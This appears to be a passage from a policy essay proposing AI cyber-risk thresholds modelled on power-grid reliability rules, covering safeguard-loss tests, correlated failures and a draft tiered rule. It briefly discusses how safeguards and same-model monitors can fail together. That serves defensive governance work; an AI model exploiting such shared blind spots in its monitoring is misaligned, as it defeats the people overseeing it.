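The procedure would resemble a grid planner's. The developer lists its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, vetting customers, monitoring use, and protecting the model's weights. For each safeguard, testers assume it has failed completely and estimate the risk with the others working. If losing any one safeguard would push the risk above the ceiling, the developer must add protection or restrict access. A model with downloadable weights would pass only if its risk stayed below the ceiling with hardly any safeguards, since the developer can no longer filter requests, monitor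 use or vet users.

Counting safeguards is not enough, because they may fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme cases for ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

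Even an unlikely shared cause can account for most of the risk that every safeguard fails. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, so all three fail together in 0.1 percent of cases. A 2 percent chance of an event that disables all of them raises the total to about 2.1 percent. Adding a fourth safeguard vulnerable to the same event would lower it only to about 2 percent.

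Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which such methods might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions apply to more than one method. One is a developer's unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires, which would weaken every safeguard at once. Their analysis is theoretical and covers mostly training methods, so it doesn't show how often real safeguards fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a related concern about software that AI models write, defend and test. If the same underlying model does all three, the defender and tester may miss the same flaws as the builder. This concern also applies when a company uses its own model to monitor its own model.

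The grid planning table partly addresses shared causes of failure by treating the loss of two lines on the same towers as a single event. An AI test should likewise remove at once all the safeguards that depend on one model, one supplier or one team. However, planners may cut off any amount of load after losing both lines, and an AI rule should not be that lenient. Dung and Mai's argument also implies that a less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails independently of the others. Two safeguards that each fail 5 percent of the time for the same reasons will both fail 5 percent of the time, but replacing one with an independent safeguard that fails 20 percent of the time cuts that risk to 1 percent.

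Unlike storms, attackers look for the weakest point and share what they learn. Testers would therefore have to repeat their tests after a serious breach or a change to the model, whereas a grid study can stay valid for a year or more.

### Fixed criteria

The precedent most relevant to AI governance is the change from self-assessment to fixed criteria in the grid security rules, which removed companies' discretion without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. The EU's grid cybersecurity rules work similarly. ENTSO-E's *Supporting document risk assessment methodology v1.0* describes an EU-wide assessment that sets common thresholds for high and critical impact.

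The stability of the quantity being measured does not carry over. A plant rated at 1,600 megawatts stays above the 1,500-megawatt line, but a model's score can rise when someone gives the model better tools. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known set of hacking challenges because the best models already solved about 93 percent of them. They ask for indicators that still leave room for models to improve, that other researchers have replicated, and that measure something close to the actual danger.

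FERC took about six and a half years to act fully on the warning about coordinated attacks, and AI rules would have to be updated faster than that. Regulators would need a fixed schedule for replacing tests, and an exception process like the one for the bulk grid that let them move a particular model up a tier when the evidence supported it.

### When a number misleads

Officials can present a political choice as a technical finding by giving it a precise number, as they did with the 75-megawatt cap. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators' limits for accidents killing 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Differences between industries can hardly explain a 100,000-fold gap, so much of it must reflect how much risk each regulator was willing to tolerate.

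Companies can also game a numerical threshold by adjusting uncertain assumptions until their estimate falls below it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can create false precision.

But vague wording hides the same choice, as Stelling and colleagues argued about companies that state no risk tolerance. People could argue about 75 megawatts because FERC and NERC had published it, which isn't possible with a term like "severe scale." Standards without numbers can also be gamed, as utilities showed when they wrote their own methods and listed no critical assets.

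Regulators can make gaming harder by fixing the tests in advance, publishing the assumptions for comment as Texas does, and asking different experts to estimate different stages of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the result. The objection still applies to using an estimated probability as a strict pass mark, but it applies much less to stating how much harm counts, which a legislature can openly debate and vote on.

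### A draft threshold for large-scale cyber harm

The draft below combines the parts that transfer. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | Direct losses in 2026 dollars, and deaths |
| Counting rule | One event is all harm from the same root cause within 90 days. Count interrupted business, repairs, ransoms and destroyed property for 12 months, plus estimated excess deaths. Leave out fines and later effects on the economy. Count only harm beyond a world without generative AI. |
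| Tier 1, large scale | More than $1 billion or 50 deaths. All developers together may add at most one event in 10 years, and each developer one in 100. |
| Tier 2, severe | More than $10 billion or 500 deaths. All developers together may add at most one event in 200 years, and each developer one in 2,000. |
| Indicator test | 60 runs with a fixed budget and fixed tools. One full takeover of a weakly defended simulated network triggers Tier 1 review, and one of a hardened network triggers Tier 2 review. Completing half the steps on average gives early warning. |
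| Safeguard-loss test | Remove each safeguard along with any that share its cause. The Tier 2 ceiling must still hold. The Tier 1 ceiling may be exceeded for at most 30 days while the developer restores protection. |
| Verifier | A government institute runs the tests. Auditors paid from a common fund check the safeguards. A separate body grades actual events. |

The Tier 1 amounts are close to California's, but the counting rule would include lost business and statistical deaths, which California's law leaves out or does not address. It would also combine related losses, such as forty related thefts of $50 million each. Tier 2 uses $10 billion, which GovAI considered more useful than $100 billion, and its ceiling is based on the one-in-200-year loss that insurers must be able to survive. If events happened as often as the ceilings allow, the smallest Tier 1 events would cost at least $100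 million a year on average and the smallest Tier 2 events at least $50 million, so the draft is stricter about rare disasters. The limits for each developer assume ten developers with equal shares.

If a model triggered a review, the developer would have to give the regulator its likelihood estimate and the results of the safeguard-loss test before release. The review would not automatically block the model. If the estimate exceeded a ceiling, the developer would have to restrict access or publicly justify an exception, which the regulator could refuse. Both Astra models would trigger Tier 2 review because of their results on Zero Energy.

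Anterola and colleagues list the evidence beyond test scores that auditors would need to check restricted access, including how often vetting accepts the wrong customers, how often accounts are compromised, and how well the weights are protected. They note that no existing body can both demand such audits and penalize a company that fails a shared threshold. Ziosi and colleagues find that many "external" AI audits let the developer choose and pay the assessor, and sometimes veto publication. The common fund, with auditors assigned by the regulator and free to publish, is meant to prevent that.

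The 60 runs are the best-supported number in the draft, since 60 is just enough to reliably detect a 5 percent success rate. The amounts of harm are political choices, so better data would not prove them right or wrong. The 90-day and 30-day periods are placeholders.

The likelihoods are by far the weakest part. Anterola and colleagues' inputs imply that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview adds one attack through a software supplier about every three years, and 0.0026 attacks a year of the types that average more than $1 billion. Nobody has measured what share of supplier attacks exceeds $1 billion. If it is one in ten, the model adds about 0.036 Tier 1 events a year, or one every 28 years, which is more than three times the developer's ceiling. If it is one in 100, the model adds about 0.006 a year and stays under the ceiling.

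The Tier 1 ceiling can be at least partly checked. If AI added one such event per decade, four or more in ten years would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so four confirmed events would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. The Tier 2 ceiling can never be checked this way, so regulators would have to extrapolate it from smaller attacks. A few years of cyber events graded under one counting rule would improve that extrapolation more than a more detailed simulation would.
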